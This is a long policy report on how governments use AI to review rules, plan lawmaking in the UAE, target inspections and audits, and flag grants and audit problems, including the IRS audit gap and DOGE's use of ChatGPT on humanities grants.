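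San Francisco's instruction to STARA was fairly neutral, because "find every duty to write a report" does not imply that the reports are useless. The bias toward cutting came afterwards, when the city asked departments which duties they could do without. Departments know best what it takes to write a report, but they are not its readers. Supervisor Shamann Walton complained that everyone "but the public" had been able to weigh in. Several of the reports that the board restored went to bodies, such as the Department on the Status of Women, outside the department that has to write them.

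Reformers reply that the tool only finds rules and that people still decide which to repeal. San Francisco's experience largely supports them. Lawyers and departments kept nearly two-thirds of the duties, and supervisors kept several more. Seven supervisors accepted fewer surveillance audits after hearing the case against the change, which was a political choice that voters can judge. Melgar objected that so many such choices had gone into one bill. Calvillo said she would send overly complex bills back to the City Attorney's Office to split into "bite-sized ordinances". Splitting bills would slow the process a little, but the board could have repealed the newspaper rack rules in a week while it argued about surveillance.

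The reply is weaker in Virginia, because the governor's office both set the target for the earlier cuts and approved them, and an agency short of its quota has a reason to accept whatever the tool suggests. In a better review, officials would also ask what each rule was meant to prevent and who would notice if it were gone, before anyone proposed cutting it. A model could find part of the answer to the first question in old committee reports. To answer the second, officials would have to ask the people who use the reports a rule requires or rely on the protection it provides.

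## Planning the whole cycle around AI: the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants to rebuild the whole correction cycle around AI, whereas Virginia and San Francisco used it for one step, finding old rules to revise. The UAE Cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office on 14 April 2025, according to *Smart Legislation With Human Oversight*, a lawyer's commentary published by Mondaq. The office will develop a system that maps the country's laws, tracks their effects every day and suggests amendments. The government expects this to make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. In late November 2026 the system was still under development, and nearly everything known about it comes from the government and its partners.

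### The office and the planned system

The office is part of the General Secretariat of the Cabinet and works with federal and local authorities and private companies, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. It will start from a database of all federal and local laws, which AI will connect to court rulings, government procedures and public services.

This map is probably the most practical part of the plan. The UAE has seven emirates, each with local laws, and financial free zones with their own commercial rules. An official who changes the definition of a "small company" in a federal law needs to know which local laws, court rulings and application forms use the old definition. As with San Francisco's search, lawyers could check the links on the map far more easily than they could notice a missing one.

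In May 2025 officials presented the plan to more than 120 government leaders. They explained that the number of regulations had grown, and that some repeated or overlapped with others, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). Together with the Cabinet's announcement and later speeches, their presentation covers every step of the cycle:

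| Step | What the government plans |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Track the effects of laws daily, follow legal changes abroad, and find gaps and contradictions |
| Gathering evidence | Connect the system to research centres and simulate a law's effects before issuing it |
| Consulting | Collect feedback on proposed laws |
| Drafting | Have AI suggest drafts for specialists to review |
| Deciding | Leave approval to people |
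| Enforcing | Connect laws to government databases so that compliance becomes automatic |
| Revising | Have AI regularly suggest amendments |

Automatic enforcement is the riskiest of these. If a law requires three documents for a trading licence, software can quickly and consistently reject every application that has only two. But if the law requires the third document because of a drafting mistake, the software would reject those applications before a clerk could point out the mistake.

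### The white paper and the companies behind it

The government set out its ideas in more detail in a white paper it launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The paper's main concept is a "digital twin" of the UAE's legal system. Engineers use the term for a live computer model of a real object, such as a jet engine. Officials could use the twin to find out which laws apply to a situation, or how a proposed law would interact with existing ones.

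Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, a law firm's account of the paper, lists its principles:

- legislative coherence and clarity take priority over "faster law";
- people oversee the system;
- the system improves continuously and adapts to change;
- the system is transparent and accessible;
- its use is secure and ethical.

Coherence should come before speed, because a fast law that contradicts another one creates more work later. But the government's best-known target is for speed, and it doesn't appear to have set a similar one for coherence. It could, for example, count how many new laws need correcting within a year. Without a measure like that, officials under pressure to show results will find it easier to demonstrate speed than coherence.

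The General Secretariat developed the paper with the consultancy PwC and with Presight, a data analytics company in the Emirati technology group G42, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). PwC's role is clearer than Presight's. In *Designing AI-Enabled Regulation for the Governments of the Future*, PwC calls itself a co-author and strategic partner, and one of its senior partners said it was contributing to the system's design. Presight (2026) described the launch as a partnership with the government, but neither Presight nor the government has announced that Presight will build the system.

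Presight is also close to the state. When Presight agreed to develop AI for Abu Dhabi's police, its vice chairman, Mansoor Al Mansoori, also chaired the emirate's health department and sat on the emirate's Executive Council, according to Zawya's *Presight and Abu Dhabi Police enter strategic cooperation agreement*. No evidence has emerged that this overlap affected the white paper. But a company that helps describe a government's needs has an interest in describing something it can sell, and an official with a position on both sides is poorly placed to object. The government could end up serving the supplier's interests, or nobody may have much reason to report that the tool doesn't work.

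### What "up to 70 percent" means

The Cabinet gave the 70 percent figure on the day it approved the office. It said that AI would reduce the time and effort needed for research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. It didn't say how long those steps take now or which kinds of law it had in mind. A month later, officials gave an even less specific estimate, saying they expected the cycle to shrink "from months to weeks".

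The percentage has two possible meanings. For a law that takes ten months, cutting the time by 70 percent leaves three months, while making the process 70 percent faster leaves 5.9 months (10/1.7). "Months to weeks" fits the first meaning better. The words "up to" weaken the claim further, because it would be true even if only one simple amendment took 70 percent less time and every other law took as long as before.

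The figure is a forecast that the Cabinet announced before the new office had built anything. Nineteen months later, the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, still presented it in a Dubai speech as the aim of an unfinished system, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). If the figure had come from tests, it would probably have changed in that time.

Suppose AI makes research, drafting and evaluation five times faster, even counting the time people spend checking its work. These steps would then take 80 percent less time. By the earlier formula, they would have to make up 87.5 percent of the whole cycle (0.7/0.8) to shorten it by the forecast 70 percent. This seems unlikely for an American rule, which has to wait for public comments and White House reviews, but more plausible in the UAE, where a law meets fewer such delays. The UAE government also counts enactment among the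 steps that AI will shorten. AI could help officials prepare the papers for that step, but ministers can save much of their own time only by giving each law less thought.

The UAE was already changing its laws quickly. Al Hammadi said in Davos that the government had updated 90 percent of federal legislation before the new system, according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). The government made these updates within four years, according to Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026). The average American rule in GAO's sample took about that long. Some updates may have been minor, but slow procedure was clearly not the UAE's main problem.

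### What exists so far

By late November 2026 the government had set up the office and published the white paper, but there was no public sign of a law amended through the system, an evaluation or an error rate. Officials may be testing parts of the system internally. Al Hammadi said the government hoped to open the system in 2027 to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists. In Davos she had also mentioned a two-year timeline for a model that other countries could use.

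Nineteen months is not long for a project of this size, and Britain's much simpler Consult was also waiting for its wider rollout. But the government could test part of the system now. Recent updates to the country's laws must have fixed many gaps and contradictions, so the government could run the system on the old versions and count how many of the known faults it finds and how many false alarms it raises. The language model may have seen the new versions in training, which would make the system look more accurate than it is, but even an error rate that is too low would be more informative than the 70 percent.

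### Whether the law caused the change

The plan depends most on monitoring, because the system is supposed to suggest improvements to a law based on the law's effects. But those effects are hard to identify, because a change that happens after a law comes into force may have nothing to do with it.

Suppose the UAE limits delivery motorcycles to 80 km/h from 1 June. Police and hospital records show 200 serious injuries among delivery riders in the three months before the change and 150 in the three months after, so a dashboard shows a fall of 25 percent. Other factors could explain the fall. Many residents leave the country during the hot summer, which may mean fewer deliveries. A delivery company may have stopped paying bonuses for speed. And if the government passed the law because injuries were unusually high that spring, they would probably have fallen anyway.

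To find the law's effect, analysts have to estimate what would have happened without it. One common method, called difference-in-differences, uses a similar group that the law did not cover. Suppose injuries among private motorcyclists fell from 120 to 96 over the same period, or by 20 percent. If injuries among delivery riders would have followed the same trend, there would have been 160 without the law:

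**effect of the law = 150 − (200 × 96/120) = 150 − 160 = −10**

The law prevented about 10 injuries, or 6 percent, instead of the 50 that the dashboard suggests. This estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Analysts can make this assumption more believable by showing that the groups changed at similar rates in earlier years, but they can't observe what would have happened that summer without the law.

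The result could also be due to chance. If injuries occur independently, these numbers are compatible with anything from a one-third reduction to an increase of nearly a third. At the same injury rates, analysts would need about seven years of data both before and after the change to distinguish a 6 percent effect from chance.

Daily tracking doesn't shorten the wait, because checking the records more often doesn't add injuries to count. It could also make the system less reliable. If the software tests 1,000 combinations of law and outcome with the usual 5 percent threshold, it will flag about 50 apparent effects even if none of the laws did anything. Repeating the tests every day produces more of these false alarms, each of which could lead to a suggested amendment.

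Frequent amendments also make it harder to tell what effect each one had. If the government lowers the speed limit to 70 km/h in August and changes the insurance rules in September, any later effect could come from either change. So a government that revises its laws every few weeks may know less about what works than one that waits longer between changes.

Simulating a law in advance does not avoid the problem, because the simulation depends on an assumption about how people will respond. For example, delivery riders might work longer hours to make up for the lower speed, and records from before the limit may not show whether they would.

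Trials are a better source of evidence, and the UAE already runs them through its RegLab, which lets companies test new technologies that existing law doesn't cover. In *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, Al Hammadi stressed the value of using evidence from such trials to understand a rule's effects before adopting it. Self-driving vehicles now operate commercially after tests through the lab, and the Cabinet is preparing a decision to regulate them. The results can still mislead, because companies that volunteer for a trial may be more careful than those that come later. The government could introduce a rule like the speed limit in different emirates at different times, in random order. Seven emirates are too few for a precise estimate, but staggering the dates would help separate the rule's effect from the season's.

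Monitoring is still useful as an alarm. If injuries doubled after a new law, officials should investigate at once, whether or not the law caused the increase. The white paper partly reflects this by suggesting that feedback could lead to "targeted guidance" or "local adjustments". Guidance is much easier to withdraw than an amendment if the alarm turns out to be false.

### Fewer delays and fewer outsiders

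The hereditary rulers of the seven emirates choose the UAE's president, and there are no political parties. The Federal National Council has 40 members, half of them elected by voters whom the rulers select. It can discuss bills and propose changes to them, but it can't block them. Most residents are foreign citizens and have no vote.

Decisions therefore face less delay, which can help to correct mistakes. The UAE's Cabinet could probably have restored Estonia's casino tax in less than the two months Estonia took. But how long a mistake lasts also depends on how soon somebody notices it, and people outside the government noticed Estonia's. If the UAE took six months to find a similar mistake and two weeks to repair it, the bad law would last more than twice as long as Estonia's did.

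Some outsiders would still complain. Companies in the UAE have lawyers and good reason to report a rule that costs them money, and the government plans to gather feedback on drafts and include public opinion in its data. Such feedback should work fairly well for catching mistakes that hurt businesses, but it will work less well for mistakes that benefit them, as Estonia's did, or that harm delivery riders, whose right to live in the country usually depends on their jobs.

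Faster changes also create work for people outside government. Marie Chowdhry, a Dubai-based lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects more frequent legal changes and closer real-time oversight, and says businesses will have to get better at responding. Her firm sells help with this, but she is probably right. A bank can pay someone to follow weekly amendments, while a small shop may not learn of one until software rejects its licence application.

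The government has responded to worries about oversight by saying that people will stay in charge. "AI may inform decision-making, but responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human," Al Hammadi said in Davos. Under the white paper's "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop" framework, an authorised person decides at every critical point. In her November speech, Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes and issues a business licence. She said the applicant must be treated fairly, know which body is responsible and be able to challenge a wrong or biased decision.

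These are sensible protections, and the right to challenge a decision matters more as automation spreads. In April 2026 the Cabinet set a target of moving half of federal government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*. But challenging a licence decision doesn't help much if the agent correctly applied a badly written law. Human approval is also a weak check if the official approving an amendment sees only the system's evidence for it. Automation bias makes the official more likely to approve it.

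The reply also leaves out who would check the people in charge. In June 2026 the UAE created a national authority for AI and data to set standards for the government's use of AI. Both the authority and the Regulatory Intelligence Office report to the Cabinet, so the same ministers oversee the system and the body that sets its standards. The government could let outsiders do some of the checking by publishing each amendment the system suggests, the evidence for it and the officials' decision. Its own principle of transparency seems to require this.

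## Choosing whom to inspect: water pollution, tax and banking

Rules have little effect if nobody checks whether people follow them, but no regulator can check everyone. American water pollution regulators inspect fewer than a tenth of the facilities they oversee each year, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about one in 190 of the tax returns filed for 2014. Many agencies, including the FDA with Elsa, now use a model to suggest whom to check. Most of these models learn from past inspections which characteristics tend to go with a violation, and are not language models. They give every site or taxpayer a risk score, and inspectors check those with the highest scores.

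### What a risk score adds

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 sites, of which 100 are breaking the rules, and can inspect 100 a year. It could choose sites at random or use a model with a precision of 40 percent, meaning that 40 of the 100 sites the model selects are breaking the rules.

| | Random selection | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Violators found | 10 | 40 |
| Inspections of sites that follow the rules | 90 | 60 |
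| Violators missed | 90 | 60 |

The model makes each inspection four times as productive, though it still misses more violators than it finds.

The gain also depends on how common violations are. If 850 of the 1,000 sites had broken some rule, 100 random inspections would find 85 of them, and even a perfect model could add only 15. Borst (2026), in *Watchdog*, reports that EPA and the states inspected 5,499 large producers of hazardous waste between 2020 and 2024 and found violations at 4,661, or 85 percent. A useful model for these sites has to predict something rarer, such as severe violations, which someone has to define.

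### Water pollution and hazardous waste

In 2018 three Stanford graduate students, Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks, applied this method to the Clean Water Act, under which EPA and the states oversee more than 300,000 facilities. According to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018), they trained models on past inspections to predict how likely a facility was to fail one, given its location, industry and inspection history. They then scored every facility, including those that nobody had inspected, and simulated four ways of reallocating inspections.

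In the scenario with the fewest constraints, inspectors would catch up to seven times as many violations. But each state has its own inspection budget, and regulators can't ignore a facility forever. When the students allowed for state budgets and gave every facility a minimum chance of inspection, the figure fell to about twice as many. With state budgets, for instance, if 60 of the 100 highest-scoring sites are in a state that can afford only 20 inspections, the other 40 inspections have to go to lower-scoring sites in other states.

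Both figures are projections. Nobody visited the facilities the models picked, so the figures depend on the scores being accurate even for kinds of facility that inspectors had rarely visited.

EPA has run a field test of a similar model for hazardous waste. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* estimated, from data covering only about 2 percent of sites, that the model would raise the share of inspections that uncover a severe violation by 46 percent. According to a seminar abstract from Bay Area Science, EPA and the model then each chose half of the facilities to inspect over several years. The model's choices turned up severe violations at a rate 79 percent higher than EPA's. If EPA's rate had been 10 in 100, the model's would have been about 18 in 100. The field result exceeded the original estimate, which could have been too high because the data were unrepresentative.

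The University of Chicago's E&E Lab, which developed the model with EPA, puts the gain at 82 percent. It says that regulators remained unconvinced when the model had only beaten their historical record, and that EPA adopted it across the hazardous waste programme after the field test. The gain is close to the more cautious of the Stanford projections and far below sevenfold, although the two programmes differ. The lab is also developing a model for the Clean Water Act that uses satellite data to detect when and where facilities pollute. Nobody appears to have field-tested the 2018 water projection.

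Inspectors also have to use the scores. Researchers estimate that a model could almost double the rate at which inspections find air pollution violations. They have proposed a trial that would give inspectors access to the scores in stages, according to *The Robot Made Me Do It*, a project page from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials.

### The racial gap in tax audits

Tax audits show that a model can treat groups very differently without data on who belongs to which group. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. It estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although the IRS does not collect data on race.

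The estimate is a range because the researchers didn't know anyone's race either. They used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability *b* that each taxpayer was Black, then calculated the gap in two ways. One method weights each return by that probability:

**audit rate for Black taxpayers = sum of *b* over audited returns / sum of *b* over all returns**

This gives 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and, with the weights reversed, 0.43 percent for others. It understates the gap because someone with a *b* of 0.5 counts half towards each group, which blurs the difference between them. The other method fits a straight line through audit rates at different values of *b* and compares its two ends. It overstates the gap because people with a higher *b* face more audits whatever their race. This may be because names and neighbourhoods also reflect income. The team confirmed both biases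 using about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records that include race. The true gap therefore probably lies between the two estimates.

Most of the gap arose among claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a refundable credit for low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audits these claimants more than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but by the team's main calculation this accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. A much larger part arose because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants, at rates of about 3 percent and 1 percent.

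### How the choice of target produced part of the gap

The IRS's main program for selecting these returns searched for overclaimed refundable credits. It could have searched for all unpaid tax, including tax on hidden income.

To compare the two targets, the researchers needed to know the errors on returns the IRS had no particular reason to suspect, so they used a separate set of 71,878 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. For the credit claimants in that set, they simulated whom the IRS would audit under each target if it kept auditing the same share of claimants, about 1.45 percent. They also simulated a perfect search for each target, which no agency could carry out because it requires knowing the errors in advance.

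| How the IRS chooses among credit claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Model predicting overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Perfect search for overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Model predicting all unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Perfect search for all unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the gap. The people who owe the most are typically business owners who report so little of their income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. Large credit errors usually involve children the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. About 27 percent of Black claimants made such an error, compared with 16 percent of other claimants. Family structure may explain part of this difference, because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's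 child even if they help support that child.

The gap depended on whether the model counted only overclaimed credits or all the tax that people owed. The researchers found no evidence that it was driven by the choice between predicting whether a return is wrong and predicting how much money is at stake.

The target doesn't explain the whole disparity, because the IRS would have audited fewer Black claimants if it had predicted overclaimed credits perfectly. Errors in prediction probably account for some of the rest. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a child belongs to the person claiming it, and these records are more often missing the father's details when the claimant is Black.

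Audits for overclaimed credits are cheap, which gave the IRS a practical reason to look for them. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. In the simulations, the model targeting all unpaid tax found an average of $10,164 per audit, compared with $5,952 for the model targeting overclaimed credits. The extra money far exceeds the extra cost, so Elzayn and colleagues conclude that reducing the gap need not conflict with efficient enforcement.

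This is true if the IRS can pay for the same number of audits. But the average audit would cost about ten times as much, so on a fixed budget the IRS could do only about a tenth as many. Each would then have to find roughly $60,000 to match the old total. The researchers accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants at first. But the cheap audits are sometimes wrong, because the IRS conducts them by post and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply, and some people who don't reply were entitled to the money.

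### What the IRS changed

The IRS acknowledged the gap in 2023. Daniel Werfel, then its commissioner, said in 2024 that the agency had acted to "dramatically reduce the number of those audits" (Fortune, 2024). The responsible division's new audits of credit claimants fell from 183,607 in the 2023 financial year to 86,521 in 2024, and staff moved to other kinds of audit, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025).

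Halving the number of audits spares many people from being audited but does not necessarily narrow the relative gap between Black claimants and others. If the IRS cut audits of both groups by the same 53 percent, their audit rates would fall from 3.00 and 1.04 percent to 1.41 and 0.49 percent, and Black claimants would still be audited at 2.9 times the rate of others.

The changes to the selection process could do more. In 2024 the IRS introduced a new scoring model within its existing program. It also changed how it weighs information about where children live, according to a letter published by the Treasury Department (2024). It planned to pilot two machine learning models, one of which would replace the existing rules for checking whether people qualify for credits. The other would look for false business expenses and test whether the IRS can check them by post, which might make the audits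 that Elzayn and colleagues favour cheaper.

By May 2025 neither pilot had produced results. TIGTA also criticised the IRS for having no measurable goal for reducing the gap. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year, and planned to wait until most cases had closed before estimating the race of the people it had audited.

GAO also noted that some of the program's risk scores differ by sex and had not changed since 2001, FedScoop reported. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* found that the IRS had judged a pilot by the revenue it raised. Revenue depends more on the size of the errors than on the share of selected returns that contain one, so an agency that wants to leave honest taxpayers alone should measure that share too.

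The IRS may now find it harder to learn whether its changes worked. The agency's research unit estimates taxpayers' race for the audit comparisons. In March 2026 GAO reported that the unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full- or part-time, and that the IRS had no plan to fill the skills gaps.

### Language models in financial supervision

Bank supervisors regularly receive reports from the banks they oversee, so a large part of their problem is deciding what to read closely. Language models are better suited to this work than to scoring factories for inspection. If 100 banks each file a 300-page risk report, a model can pull out every statement about commercial property loans and compare them across banks. A supervisor can then check each statement against the original page. The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, has a text-analysis tool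 called Athena that helps its staff search and compare documents.

Israel's Capital Market Authority is developing a tool that combines language processing with financial models to spot risks and suspected fraud earlier. It collects information on insurance and savings from websites. The tool was still a proof of concept when the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* described it, so it had no field results to compare with EPA's. The OECD found that economic regulators were generally at an early stage of using AI.

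A supervisor could test such a tool on old filings from banks that later got into trouble. The supervisor should change the banks' names first, in case the model learned in training which ones failed.

Banks also write their own filings and, like drug companies applying to the FDA, could learn to word bad news so that the tool misses it. The supervisor should compare what a bank writes with its reported losses and what examiners find on site.

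### What past inspections leave out

Inspection records cover only the places where inspectors looked. Suppose 10 percent of sites in each of two districts break the rules, but inspectors have made 90 visits to one district and 10 to the other. Their records will show about nine violations in the first district and one in the second. A crude model that counts violations would send inspectors back to the first district, where the new violations they found would seem to confirm that choice.

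A better model would use the rate of violations per visit, but 10 visits are too few to estimate that rate reliably. If each visit has a 10 percent chance of finding a violation, there is a 35 percent chance that all 10 find none (0.9 to the power of 10). The model might then rate the second district as safe, and inspectors would not go back to check.

Companies can also learn to avoid the signals. The Stanford students warned that facility owners might manipulate the data they report, or relax their standards once they know their risk score is low. Outsiders could sometimes manipulate the data too. A project in Italy's Lazio region trained a model to find hygiene complaints in TripAdvisor reviews, and a restaurant could try to send inspectors to a rival by posting fake complaints about it.

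The IRS keeps its selection criteria confidential to make this harder, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to discover or explain a racial gap. Elzayn's team included an IRS employee and had access to confidential data, but still could not publish details of how the IRS selects returns.

### Reserving some inspections for random selection

A regulator can deal with much of this by choosing some sites at random, as the Stanford students recommend. In the example with 1,000 sites, it could use 80 of its 100 inspections on the highest-scoring sites and 20 on sites drawn at random from the other 920. If the model's precision stays at 40 percent, the 80 inspections find 32 violators. The remaining 68 are among the 920 sites, so the 20 random inspections find one or two. The total number of violators found falls from 40 to about 33.

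In return, no site can assume it will escape inspection, because each low-scoring site now has a 2.2 percent chance of being inspected every year. If the fine is $500,000, a violation costs the site's owner about $10,900 a year on average, so breaking the rule to save $10,000 no longer pays. Without random inspections, the expected fine for a site that knows its score is low would be zero.

The random inspections also show what the model misses, but slowly. Over five years, 100 random inspections might find seven violators, which would be consistent with a true violation rate of about 3 to 14 percent. A small agency would have to wait years for a useful estimate or set aside more of its inspections for random selection.

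The IRS has long audited some returns at random. It did around 14,000 of these audits a year between 2010 and 2014, and they made up about 2 percent of audited returns for 2014. They burden the honest taxpayers selected, because examiners go through nearly every line of the return. But without them, Elzayn and colleagues could not have compared the two targets in this way.

Cutting ordinary audits also reduces what a model can learn. Particle News, a news aggregator, says an IRS official told GAO that one audit-selection model might stop being used, partly for this reason.

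### Finding breaches and having staff to pursue them

After an inspector finds a violation, the regulator's staff have to order repairs, negotiate a penalty or go to court. Suppose each case takes 10 days of staff time and the regulator has 200 days a year, enough for 20 cases. It can pursue all 10 violators it finds with random inspections, but only 20 of the 40 it finds with the model, so the rest have to wait. Finding four times as many violators therefore only doubles the number of cases it pursues. The model is still worth having, because the regulator can start with the 20 worst cases.

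A model can rank the most dangerous sites first, but people still have to inspect them. Over five years, EPA and the states never inspected 1,328 of the 6,827 large hazardous waste producers, according to figures that Borst reports. AI can reduce some of the paperwork that follows a visit. Peru's water regulator uses it to turn inspectors' tables into written reports, which specialists then check, the OECD says.

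The IRS needs far less staff time when it audits by post, because it can refuse a credit if nobody answers its letter. The taxpayer has to do much of the work, finding documents to prove where a child lived, often while the IRS holds back the refund.

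## Acting on what the AI flags: US health audits and humanities grants

If a model wrongly flags a factory, an inspector visits and finds nothing wrong, which wastes about a day's work. The mistake does much more harm if the agency cuts off someone's money because of the flag and leaves them to prove that the flag was wrong.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) now uses AI to look for problems in old audits, and can withhold money from states, hospitals and charities that have not fixed those problems. In 2025 DOGE staff used ChatGPT while deciding which humanities grants to cancel, and a judge has since ruled the cancellations unlawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ended before ChatGPT existed, used simple arithmetic to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe it.

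### A search through five years of audits

States, universities, charities and other bodies outside the federal government must have a "single audit" for any year in which they spend $1 million or more of federal money. According to HHS, an auditor checks their accounts and whether they followed the rules of selected programmes, such as rules on who could receive help. The report is due within nine months of the end of the financial year. The federal agency that awarded the money then has six months to issue a decision on any problems.

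On 21 May 2026 HHS launched the Audit Enforcement and Risk Oversight initiative (AERO), which uses AI to analyse at least five years of these audits across all 50 states. According to HHS, the first results showed that some states and grantees had left serious weaknesses in their financial controls unfixed for five years or more. Hundreds of grantees had not submitted a required audit, and some were more than two years late. HHS wrote to every state governor and treasurer, warning that it would no longer tolerate this.

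It promised to help organisations that want to fix their problems. With the others, it can use powers it already had:

- withholding payments until the organisation acts;
- refusing to cover the costs concerned;
- suspending or ending a grant;
- starting proceedings to bar the organisation from federal awards;
- denying it new money.

HHS described the software only as "next-generation AI analytical tools". *HHS launches AI-powered audit crackdown on states, grantees* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had helped to build it. Particle.news' *HHS Launches AERO to Use AI, Including ChatGPT, to Scan Five Years* reports that Gustav Chiarello, the assistant secretary in charge, said the programme would use ChatGPT alongside other AI systems. In its announcement, HHS did not give an error rate or say whether a person checks each flag or how a grantee can contest one. It also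 did not name any organisation it had already penalised under the initiative.

The missing details matter more for some flags than for others. Software can find a late audit by comparing two dates, and a grantee can correct a mistaken flag by sending the receipt. Deciding that a grantee has ignored a weakness takes judgement. An auditor might report in 2023 that a clinic had no proof of income for 6 of 60 patients, and in 2025 that 4 of 60 forms lacked a signature. A model could treat these as one problem neglected for two years, when the clinic had fixed the first problem and then made a different mistake.

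Some findings may also be unresolved because HHS has not dealt with them. If HHS published how often it meets its own six-month deadline, outsiders could tell how much of the delay comes from the grantees.

### What the hospitals' lawyers argue

Lawyers have already told hospitals how they could fight AERO. They argue that HHS would have to justify a penalty with reasons that satisfy *State Farm* and *Chenery*, but may be unable to show why its AI flagged an organisation. They also say that HHS is judging old audits by a new standard, which it should have put through notice and comment. A hospital that followed every rule could still lose money, they add, if HHS penalises the state that passes federal funds on to it. They advise hospitals to request the tool's methods and validation studies before replying to any letter from HHS (National Law Review).

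These arguments come from a law firm's article for potential clients, and their publication doesn't mean a court has endorsed them. The claim about a new standard depends on the lawyers' statement that AERO "re-scores" old audits. HHS did not use that word and said it was looking for problems that organisations had left unresolved. If HHS only uses AI to find overdue work under existing rules, it probably doesn't need to invite public comments first, just as it wouldn't if staff reread the files. The argument is much stronger if the tool gives each hospital a new risk score and HHS penalises those that score badly.

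The demand for reasons is sound in both cases, and HHS could meet it fairly easily with a letter that cites the audit, the finding and the missed deadline. The letter would not need to mention AI. The lawyers accept that an AI flag can justify further investigation.

### What DOGE asked ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds books, archives, documentaries and similar work. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. A senior NEH official could remember only a couple of earlier cancellations in roughly two decades, and the examples he gave involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

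Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes how it happened. President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had rated how closely each grant was connected to DEI. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Neither had previously worked in government or judged humanities projects.

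Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had not connected to DEI. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. It did not have the grant applications, and Fox and Cavanaugh had not read them either. Fox never defined DEI, and the words "at all" meant that even a slight connection could count.

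| Project | Why ChatGPT answered yes |
|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry had influenced city officials and affected waste management |
| Digitising old books with movable flaps | It promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts" |
| A documentary on a massacre of Black Americans after the Civil War | The event had affected Black civil rights |
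| Discussions about Chinese American veterans | They recognised those veterans' contributions |

ChatGPT answered no for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature, because it "focuses on veterans".

Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose grants for cancellation. He did not tell NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, where the answers had come from. McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants whose stated reasons showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE then wrote the cancellation letters and sent them under McDonald's name.

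ChatGPT probably had less influence on the outcome than this suggests, and seems mostly to have supplied reasons for cancellations that DOGE already wanted. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, so a "no" from ChatGPT offered little protection. DOGE cancelled some grants only because the previous administration had awarded them.

Using AI did not save much work either. The spreadsheet of answers has about 1,160 rows, and a person spending two minutes on each description could read them all in about 39 hours. DOGE saved far more time by not reading the applications, which would have taken 29 working weeks at an hour each.

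### Why the government lost

McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds:

1. **Authority.** Congress gave the power over these grants to NEH's chair and gave DOGE none.
2. **Free speech.** The government had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants for viewpoints it associated with DEI, and for their association with the Biden administration.
3. **Equal protection.** It had violated the Fifth Amendment by selecting grants because they concerned people of a particular race, religion, sex or other protected group.

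None of these forbids an agency to use AI. DOGE would have lacked authority even if Fox had read every application carefully, although Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) puts the AI in its headline. The free-speech ground doesn't depend on ChatGPT either, because officials who cancel a grant for its viewpoint break the same rule whether or not they use software. McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, so her ruling does not settle how thoroughly an agency must check a model's answers under that test.

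ChatGPT mattered most to the third ground. For hundreds of projects, its short explanations showed that it had answered yes solely because the project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group. McMahon held that the government could not blame ChatGPT for these classifications, because they became the government's own when it adopted them. If other courts agree, HHS will be just as responsible for any classification that AERO produces.

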